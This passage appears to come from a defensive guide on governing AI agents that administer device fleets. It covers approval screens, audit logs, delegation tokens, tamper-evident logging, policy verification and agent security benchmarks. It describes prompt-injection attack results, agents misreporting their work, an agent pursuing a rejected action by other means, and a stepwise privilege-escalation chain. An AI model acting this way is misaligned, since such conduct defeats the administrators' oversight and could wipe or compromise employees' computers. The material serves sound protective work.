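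Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original restriction, showing the exact action as a trusted program recorded it, stating its combined effect with earlier steps, and linking each claim to evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that the prompt should show whether staff can undo the action. For the move from the pilot group to the second stage, the approver might see this:

| Item | What the screen shows |
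|---|---|
| Instruction | "Extend only if at least 95% of the pilot group has installed the update" |
| Exact action | Install browser update 142.1 on 4,000 named devices, with 24 hours' notice of a restart |
| Effect | The update will have reached 4,800 of 80,000 computers |
| Evidence | 770 of 800 pilot machines installed it, 12 reported errors and 18 were offline |
| Missing evidence | Nobody knows whether the 18 offline machines will install it correctly |
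| Reversal | Staff removed the update from five pilot machines without problems, but removal restores the security flaw |
| Source of the request | The patching agent, after reading logs from the 12 machines with errors |

An ordinary program should fill in every row from the management server's records and the written instruction. Here 770 out of 800 is 96.25%, so the request meets the condition. The approver then only has to decide whether the 12 errors matter, for example because they all come from computers in the payroll office.

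A rejection must also stop the agent from pursuing the same action by other means. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Anthropic's automated reviewer hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A fleet operator could similarly have the executor suspend the agent after repeated rejections, so that the agent can't keep rewording a rejected script until a tired approver accepts it.

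## What must the audit log record?

When an agent wipes the wrong laptop, the company has to find out who asked for the wipe, what the agent had read, which rule allowed the wipe and who approved it. A management server's log may show only the account that sent the command. If the agent acts under an administrator's account, the log shows the administrator's name rather than the agent's.

When an agent signs in as a person, investigators can't determine which of them was responsible for an unauthorised action. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, raised this problem in a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comparing the practice to giving someone else your password.

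In The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), the security company Token describes an assistant it built that opens pages and fills in forms in a user's browser. The server could not tell the assistant's clicks from the user's because both came from the same signed-in session. Token could fix this because it had written both the assistant and the application. A company whose agent works in Intune's console through an administrator's browser can't change the console.

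An agent with its own account, like the one Microsoft now creates for Intune's Vulnerability Remediation Agent, avoids this confusion. But the agent's name alone doesn't show which employee made the request.

### One wipe, logged twice

Suppose a company lets its help-desk agent prepare wipes of lost laptops, which the patching agent's role would forbid. A sales employee reports leaving laptop 4127 on a train. The agent swaps two digits and prepares a wipe of laptop 4172, which belongs to someone in finance. An administrator named Lee approves the wipe. If the agent uses Lee's account, the server's log might contain only this:

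```
14:12  admin.lee  Wipe  device 4172  Success
```

Anyone reading this line would conclude that Lee had wiped a colleague's laptop for no apparent reason. A better entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Sales employee 2051, signed in with a second login check |
| Agent and version | helpdesk-agent-02, release 3.4 (model, instructions and tools) |
| Triggering input | Ticket 88213, "I left laptop 4127 on the train", with a hash of the full text |
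| Policy decision | Allowed by wipe rule 12: one device, within the hourly cap, approval required |
| Approver | Administrator Lee, 14:10 |
| Exact command | Wipe device 4172 and keep no user data |
| Target devices | 4172, assigned to finance employee 933 |
| Result | Server accepted the command at 14:12, device began the wipe at 14:20 |

The ticket and the command contain different numbers, so the agent's mistake is obvious. The entry also shows that rule 12 did not check who owned the laptop and that Lee missed the discrepancy. The company can then fix the rule and the approval screen as well as the agent.

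The log should record the agent's version because an agent's behaviour can change when its vendor replaces the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to the signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity at every critical operation. Microsoft recommends a stable identity instead. A log can support both approaches by recording a permanent name and the current version. Customers who use a hosted model may have to rely on the version number the vendor reports.

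The log should record the input that triggered each action, so that investigators can tell whether an agent was manipulated or overreached on its own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they would not treat it as the main cause of a control incident. Investigators can apply this distinction only if they have the text the agent read. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the distinction is just as useful for device fleets. If an instruction was planted, untrusted text needs to be better separated, while an agent that overreached without one may need narrower rights or a different model.

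If a command goes to a group, the log should list every device in the group at that moment, because membership may change by the next day. It should also include requests that the policy check refused. Token records its assistant's blocked moves. On a fleet, a run of refusals may be the first sign that planted text is influencing the agent.

The agent should not write any of these fields. The help-desk system can record the requester and the ticket, the policy check can record its decision, and the executor can record the exact command. All of them should attach the same request number so that investigators can match the records. None should record a working credential. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in logs, where anyone with read access can steal them.

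### Naming both the employee and the agent

The management server can log the employee and the agent together only if the command arrives with both names. Under OAuth, a program shows a service a token, a small and usually signed file that specifies whom the program represents and what it may do. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next service.

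The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the service sees only the user and can't tell that a program is acting. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token names both. The user appears as the subject ("sub") and the program as the actor ("act"). For the lost laptop, a simplified token might contain this:

```
{
  "aud": "https://fleet.example.com",
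  "exp": 1796134500,
  "sub": "employee-2051",
  "scope": "wipe-own-device",
  "act": {
    "sub": "executor",
    "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent-02" }
  }
}
```

The token is for the fleet's management server and expires at 14:15 UTC on 1 December 2026. The executor is acting for employee 2051 and received the request from the help-desk agent. Each further handover adds another layer to the token, with the earliest actor innermost. If the server reads these fields and has a record of who owns each laptop, it can refuse to wipe laptop 4172 because that laptop does not belong to employee 2051. A token issued to impersonate Lee would have allowed the wipe.

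Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, here the executor; earlier actors in the chain are for information only. A company that wants to bar the help-desk agent from wiping devices must therefore do so in the policy check, before the executor uses the token. The login service determines whether the token includes both names, so the company should check that it does. Since the token contains neither the ticket nor the approver's name, the log has to record them separately.

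*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors from one token exchange to the next. When a request passes through several systems, one in the middle could drop the help-desk agent's name. The paper proposes six ways to handle the chain, some of which reveal only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format across several kinds of token and a way to classify the actor, which could help a server tell an agent from a person. Both are drafts and may change. Web Bot Auth, another draft standard, lets a website verify which agent sent a request but, as The Hacker News notes, doesn't cover the person the agent works for.

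NIST began its own project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

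In August, NIST recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also pointed to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry authorisation details through a chain of people and agents and help narrow the rights at each step. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples using commercial products. Companies that deploy fleet agents before the guide is published will have to choose their own log fields.

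### Protecting the log

An agent that can delete its own log can hide its mistakes. The hypothetical patching agent that deleted firewall logs could do this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The patching agent's role forbids deleting logs altogether.

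The policy check and the executor need permission only to add entries to the log. Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted until a set period has passed. The people who administer this storage should be different from those who administer the fleet, and should use accounts outside the directory that controls the fleet. Otherwise, an attacker who creates a Global Administrator account, as the attackers reportedly did at Stryker, might also be able to erase the evidence.

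Hash chaining reveals changes that get past these restrictions. The logging program calculates a hash for each entry from its text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Suppose someone wants to hide the mix-up over the lost laptop by changing 4127 to 4172 in the first of three entries. The short hashes in the table are invented for illustration.

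| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee 2051 reports laptop 4127 lost | 9b3e | 4d06 |
| 2. Lee approves a wipe of laptop 4172 | 52c7 | c19f |
| 3. Executor sends the wipe to laptop 4172 | e81a | 07b5 |

If the intruder changes only the text, a checking program calculates 4d06 for the first entry but finds 9b3e stored beside it. If the intruder replaces that hash too, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because it depends on the first. The intruder has to recalculate all three hashes.

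An intruder with full control of the storage can alter an entry and recompute every hash after it, producing a consistent false chain. The company therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder can't reach, such as an outside auditor's system. If the auditor holds e81a for an entry and the log now shows 07b5 for the same entry, someone has rewritten the log. The outside copy also exposes an intruder who deletes the last entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. Entries written since the last copy aren't protected, so a company with a busy fleet might send a copy every minute.

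### Comparing the server's log with the devices

A hash chain protects log entries once they are written, but it can't show that they were true. An intruder who controls the management server, as REvil did with Kaseya's, could make it send ransomware and log a routine update. The executor's log wouldn't reveal this either, because the intruder can send commands without using the executor.

The devices have separate evidence. Windows can record which programs start and which PowerShell scripts run, and independent security software keeps similar records. Each laptop should send these records promptly to a collector that the fleet's administrators don't control. An ordinary program can then compare them with the server's log:

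| Server's log | Device's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Install update 142.1 | Installed a file with the approved hash | Normal operation |
| Install update 142.1 | Ran a file with a different hash | Someone replaced the file |
| Install update 142.1 | Nothing | The laptop is offline, the installation failed or someone stopped the recording |
| Nothing | Ran a script as SYSTEM | Someone controls the server, or another management tool sent the script |

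A script that ran on a device but is missing from the server's log should trigger an immediate alert. A missing device record is usually less urgent, since a laptop may be offline for a week. But if hundreds of laptops stop sending records just after receiving the same command, the company should investigate immediately.

The device's records are not fully trustworthy either. A malicious command that runs as SYSTEM can delete them or stop the laptop from sending them, and a wipe erases whatever the laptop has not yet sent. The comparison is still useful because an intruder would have to falsify the records on every affected laptop before they reached the collector. But the comparison would not have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because the server and the devices would all have recorded the same genuine update.

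The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. An agent may report that it has patched 800 laptops when it has only sent 800 commands.

### Explanations, volume and speed

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't prove why an agent acted. A language model can write an explanation for any action, but that explanation is just more model output and may not describe the actual cause. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent what it did. Repeating the request may not show why the agent acted either, because a model can act differently when given the same prompt again.

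The log should therefore label the agent's explanation as a statement by the agent and keep it apart from facts that other programs recorded. The explanation can still help expose a problem. If an agent says it will restart the update service and then requests a wipe, a program can flag the contradiction without knowing the cause.

Long runs also produce a lot of text, much of it repetitive. If an agent handles 400 requests a day and reads and writes 2 MB of text for each, full transcripts would take up about 290 GB a year, while 2 KB entries like the one for the lost laptop would need less than 0.3 GB. Storing 290 GB is inexpensive, but finding one wrong digit in it is hard. The company could keep the short entries for years and the transcripts for 90 days, and include each transcript's hash in its entry to reveal any later changes to the transcript.

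Companies may use another AI to search the log. The log must preserve each ticket's exact words, which exposes this AI to prompt injection. Like the model that reads incoming tickets, it should therefore have no tools. It should normally see only fields with fixed values, such as the device number and the policy decision. A person can open the original text when a case needs it.

A log also prevents harm only if a person or system acts on it in time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and recommend monitoring that can raise an alert or pause the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity.

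At the 400 wipes a minute reported at Stryker, 6,000 devices would be wiped if a technician took 15 minutes to respond to an alert. A program that suspended the sending account ten seconds after the first wipe without a matching approval would limit the loss to about 67 devices, provided the server enforced the suspension and had no more wipes queued.

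## How can the limits be tested before and during use?

Before a company connects an agent to its fleet, it needs to know what the agent can do and what it tends to do. An analyst can work out what the agent can do from its permissions, without running it, but only trials can measure how the model uses those permissions. Even if an agent has refused a thousand requests to wipe laptops, it may still have permission to wipe them, and someone who steals its credential could use that permission without going through the model.

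*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes that companies keep a record of each deployed agent's tools, data, credentials and approvals, separate from any benchmark score. Staff can sign the record and compare it with the previous version to spot new rights.

### What the rules allow

Most teams test access rules with examples, such as whether a certain technician can restart a certain laptop, but examples miss cases nobody thought of. Cedar, a language Amazon developed for writing access rules, lets a program check every possible request instead. Amazon Web Services released open-source tools for this in June 2025 and describes them in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

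In Cedar, as in Progent, "forbid" rules take precedence and a request that matches no rule fails. Cedar's analysis tool translates the rules into a logical formula for a solver. To compare two sets of rules, the solver searches for a request and an arrangement of users and groups for which one set allows the request and the other refuses it (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). If no such combination exists, the solver has proved that the sets are equivalent. *Cedar* (2024) attributes this certainty partly to deliberate limits on what the language can express.

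In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three that seem to do the same thing. Comparing the old and new rules shows that owners can no longer open their own private photos.

The same comparison can check a safety property. Suppose a company wrote this rule for its technicians, and later added an agent to their team so that it could restart laptops:

```
permit (principal in Team::"help-desk",
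        action in [Action::"restart", Action::"wipe"],
        resource);
```

The company wants to be sure that no agent can wipe a device without approval. For every agent a, device d and set of circumstances c, this means

allowed(a, wipe, d, c) ⇒ approved(c).

Staff can write the property as a rule of its own:

```
forbid (principal is Agent,
        action == Action::"wipe",
        resource)
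unless { context.approved };
```

They then compare the rules with and without this addition. If the two sets were equivalent, the original rules would already have excluded unapproved wipes. In this case, the tool would report that the longer set is "less permissive" for agents and wipes, because the original rule lets every member of the team wipe any device. Keeping the new rule blocks unapproved wipes by agents. It covers every account of the type "Agent", so it still applies if someone adds the agent to another team or places one team inside another.

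AWS also uses Cedar in a gateway between agents and their tools. According to AWS, the service's strictest setting analyses each new rule together with all existing ones and rejects it if the combined rules would be too permissive. Intune has its own system of roles, so a company would use Cedar in the policy check in front of the executor.

### Chains of permitted steps

The solver examines one request at a time. An agent could also take several permitted steps, each of which gives it a new right or a new identity. To find such chains, an analyst starts with the agent's rights, R₀, and repeatedly adds every right that someone with the current set could obtain without a person's approval:

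Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ G(Rₖ),

where G(R) is the set of rights obtainable from R. When a round adds nothing, the set is complete. No chain of roles lets the agent wipe a device without approval if that right is missing from the final set. With a fixed list of 500 rights, the search takes at most 500 rounds.

In this hypothetical case, the agent starts with no right to wipe anything:

| Round | New right | How the agent obtains it |
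|---|---|---|
| Start | Edit the group "Onboarding helpers" | Staff granted it so that the agent could set up accounts for new employees |
| 1 | Use the "Device support" role | The group holds this role, and the agent adds itself to the group |
| 2 | Act as an old migration program | The role can add credentials to programs |
| 3 | Wipe devices without approval | Staff excluded the program from the approval rule during a laptop replacement and never removed the exclusion |

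A review of the agent's own role would miss this. The Cedar rule above would miss it too, because the final request comes from a program rather than an account of the type "Agent". Staff can break the chain at any step, most easily by removing the old exclusion.

The search covers only the links that staff have entered. For example, staff have to list the right to run scripts as one way to wipe a device.

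A role that passes these checks may still not be the narrowest, and there may be no single narrowest role. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analysed the permission tables for Microsoft Graph. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks, more than one smallest set of permissions was sufficient, and the competing sets always authorised different operations. Microsoft's privilege scale doesn't show which set to choose, since it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 API endpoints and one that reaches 355. A company therefore has to compare the actions each set would allow and choose one that excludes wipes and scripts.

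### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose a company gives two agents separate jobs in a staged rollout. The pilot agent writes a report on the pilot group and can extend the update once it has approval. The review agent reads the report and can approve the extension, but cannot install anything. Despite this separation of duties, a pilot agent misled by planted text can write a false report, get approval from the review agent and send a harmful update to the other 79,200 computers.

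Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such combinations. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. It then looks for three patterns:

- An agent can influence the agent that approves its actions, as in the rollout.
- An agent that grants approvals can also influence the agent that receives them.
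- Connected agents can together reach two areas that company policy keeps apart.

In Parisel's example with ten agents, two pairs match one of the first two patterns, although all four agents stay within their individual limits.

To avoid flagging every shared folder, the method keeps an arrow only if the agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the organisation. The distance between two resources is

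d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both and F, between 1 and 2, reflects how sensitive they are. In the example, F is 1.75. Finance and Engineering belong to the same division at depth 1, so d is about 0.22, which is also the threshold for keeping an arrow.

That filter could hide the rollout problem. If everything both agents handle belongs to one device-management team at depth 3, d is about 0.014 and the filter removes the arrow. The distance also ignores what an agent does to a resource, so reading a laptop's status and wiping the laptop are at distance zero. A fleet operator could keep every arrow by setting the threshold to zero, but this would cause more false alarms. Parisel presents a theory with a worked example and has not measured how many of its warnings would be useful.

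### Tests of how agents and defences use privilege

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the defence layer that decides whether an agent's call may run. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment, while an attacker wants the agent to redirect a different payment using the same tool. If the agent never attempts the redirection, an ordinary benchmark records no successful attack, even if the defence would have allowed it. Sharma and colleagues therefore presented the calls directly to the defence, without an agent.

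The 10,471 tests were built from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and 9,039 of them offered a call that the task did not need. Leakage is the share of such calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm. A reversible read counts as 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts as 27. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote each defence's policy or judged the calls.

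| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, a model that judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | None |
| AC4A, a policy that a model writes once per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's automated reviewer | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |

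For comparison, a list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments leaked 35.5%. Progent and AC4A leaked almost equally, but agents completed far fewer tasks with AC4A, so task completion can't be inferred from leakage, or leakage from task completion. The order of the first four defences is uncertain because AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% when Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input.

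The method would transfer well to fleet administration, even though that work doesn't resemble banking or travel bookings. A company can start from a permitted request, such as installing update 142.1 on the pilot group with 24 hours' notice, and change one detail at a time. The policy check should reject a withdrawn version, a larger group or one hour's notice. If staff wrote the rules by hand, the check will give the same results on every run.

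Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested the models themselves by connecting agents to 122 real tools for cloud servers, databases, email and local files. They gave the agents 100 ordinary requests, each needing between five and six tools on average, and planted instructions that gave a plausible reason for a harmful action. Each model faced 500 attack cases in each of two modes, one where it chose every step as it went and one where it wrote a plan first.

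| Model | Successful attacks, step by step | Successful attacks, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The average was 84.8%. These models had no added defences, and vendors have since released stronger ones, so a current agent may do much better. The setting is still fairly close to fleet work, because the tools could disrupt real infrastructure and about a quarter of the attacks tried to do so.

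Administrators could also ask an agent to draft its own permissions. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, gave frontier models 120 terminal tasks and asked which files each task would need to read, write or execute. The models often left out necessary permissions and granted unnecessary or sensitive ones in the same answer. More reasoning time didn't solve this and made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Results improved when a model first simulated the task to list everything it might need and then reviewed every entry. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model. The tasks resemble writing permissions for a runbook on one machine, but not choosing which of 80,000 machines the runbook may run on.

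Other tests come closer to daily IT work. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) used 128 tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), such as restarting services and clearing old files. It also used banking and Slack tasks. Claude Code's permission checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The samples are small, but these errors are a reason not to rely on a model to infer the limits of a vague request. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair containers, virtual machines and physical servers. It checks whether the repair lasts, whether the agent cleaned up afterwards and whether it took unsafe shortcuts. A company could apply the same three checks to an agent that repairs laptops.

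### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent completes n trials without a harmful action. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or ten failures a day at 10,000 actions a day. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise this upper bound to about 0.16%, or 16 failures a day.

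| Failures to rule out, at 10,000 actions a day | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| More than ten a day | 3,000 |
| More than one a day | 30,000 |
| More than one a year | About 11 million |

The calculation assumes the trials are independent and resemble real work. Running 100 tickets 30 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because an agent that handles a ticket correctly once will probably do so again. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by treating each task, rather than each test, as one observation when calculating their margins of error.

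The calculation is also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If one planted message in 10,000 works, an attacker who can try 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker can then use that message on every company with the same agent. A company should have skilled testers attack its agent, but if they can't break it, the company still won't know the agent's failure rate.

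No realistic number of trials can show that an agent will almost never wipe the wrong laptop. Removing the agent's permission to wipe laptops, and proving that no sequence of steps restores it, gives far stronger assurance. Trials are more useful for actions the agent must be able to take, such as choosing which repair to run.

### Checks on a working fleet

Permissions change after the first review, so staff should repeat the search for chains whenever a role, group or exclusion changes. They should also compare the rights the agent holds with those it has used, for example over the past 90 days. This comparison alone doesn't show which rights the agent needs. The agent should keep the right to pause a rollout in an emergency, even if it has never used it. It may also often use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, as many models did in Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios.

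*Aletheia* (2026) offers a more direct test for coding agents, which is to remove a permission and repeat the task. If the task still succeeds, it didn't need the permission. A company can do this on a test fleet of, say, 50 machines, as long as the tasks include rare but legitimate ones. The test fleet should have its own management account, so that a mistake cannot reach employees' computers. The fleet should also include laptops that are asleep, are short of disk space or contain Windows junctions, which can redirect clean-up scripts to the wrong folders.

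Trials should cover the controls around the agent as well. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, recommends that a benchmark specify the approval path, the condition for passing the first small release, the measure that triggers a rollback and the longest acceptable response time. On the test fleet, staff could release an update that makes three machines stop reporting and measure how long the rollout takes to halt.

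Some faults exist only in the live system, such as an exclusion that someone forgot to remove. Staff can look for them with drills in which they ask the agent to do something forbidden that would cause no harm if the limit failed. For example, they might ask it to wipe a spare laptop that holds no data, or to run a script that only creates an empty file.

Each drill needs two versions. In the first, staff send the request to the agent. In the second, they use the agent's credential to send the command directly to the management server. If the agent refuses the request, staff still don't know whether the server would have accepted the command. The second version tests that, and also shows whether the alert reaches the technician on duty.

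*SudoBench* (2026) uses 135 pairs of scenarios, each presenting the same request once where the agent should comply and once where it should refuse. A fleet drill could use the same method by having an employee report their own laptop lost and then having a colleague report the same laptop. If the agent refuses both times, it has failed to recognize who has authority.

An agent needs new trials after a model update, even if its permissions stay the same. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 raised Permission Assistant's leakage from 8.1% to 12.9%. AC4A's leakage fell from 11.1% to 9.0%, but it allowed fewer of the necessary calls. Companies should keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same tests, plus some new ones that nobody has used to tune the agent. Small differences take many trials to detect. A company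 needs roughly 1,100 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

### Counting refusals and delay

A policy check that refuses everything has no leakage, so a fair test also has to measure the problems the limits cause. Surapani and colleagues list wrongly refused requests, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and whether the audit trail stays intact. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the policy check wrongly refuses 2% of them, staff have 200 cases to resolve, which takes ten hours a day at three minutes each.

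Staff can measure how much the limits hinder an agent by running the same tasks with and without them, as *Permission Denied* (2026) does for coding agents with restricted network access, file access and administrator rights. They should first confirm that each task is possible under the limits, or they will blame the agent for failures that the limits made unavoidable.

A company can also test a stricter rule on live traffic without enforcing it. AWS offers a "log only" setting in which its gateway evaluates a new rule on every request and records the result, while continuing to enforce the existing rules. After two weeks, staff can see how many legitimate requests the new rule would have refused.

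Tests should report the delay a defence adds separately for each kind of action, including the slowest cases as well as the average. Five more seconds hardly affect an overnight patch, but they could matter when an agent isolates an infected laptop. Sharma and colleagues did not measure delay, although all five defences they tested add some by calling a language model.
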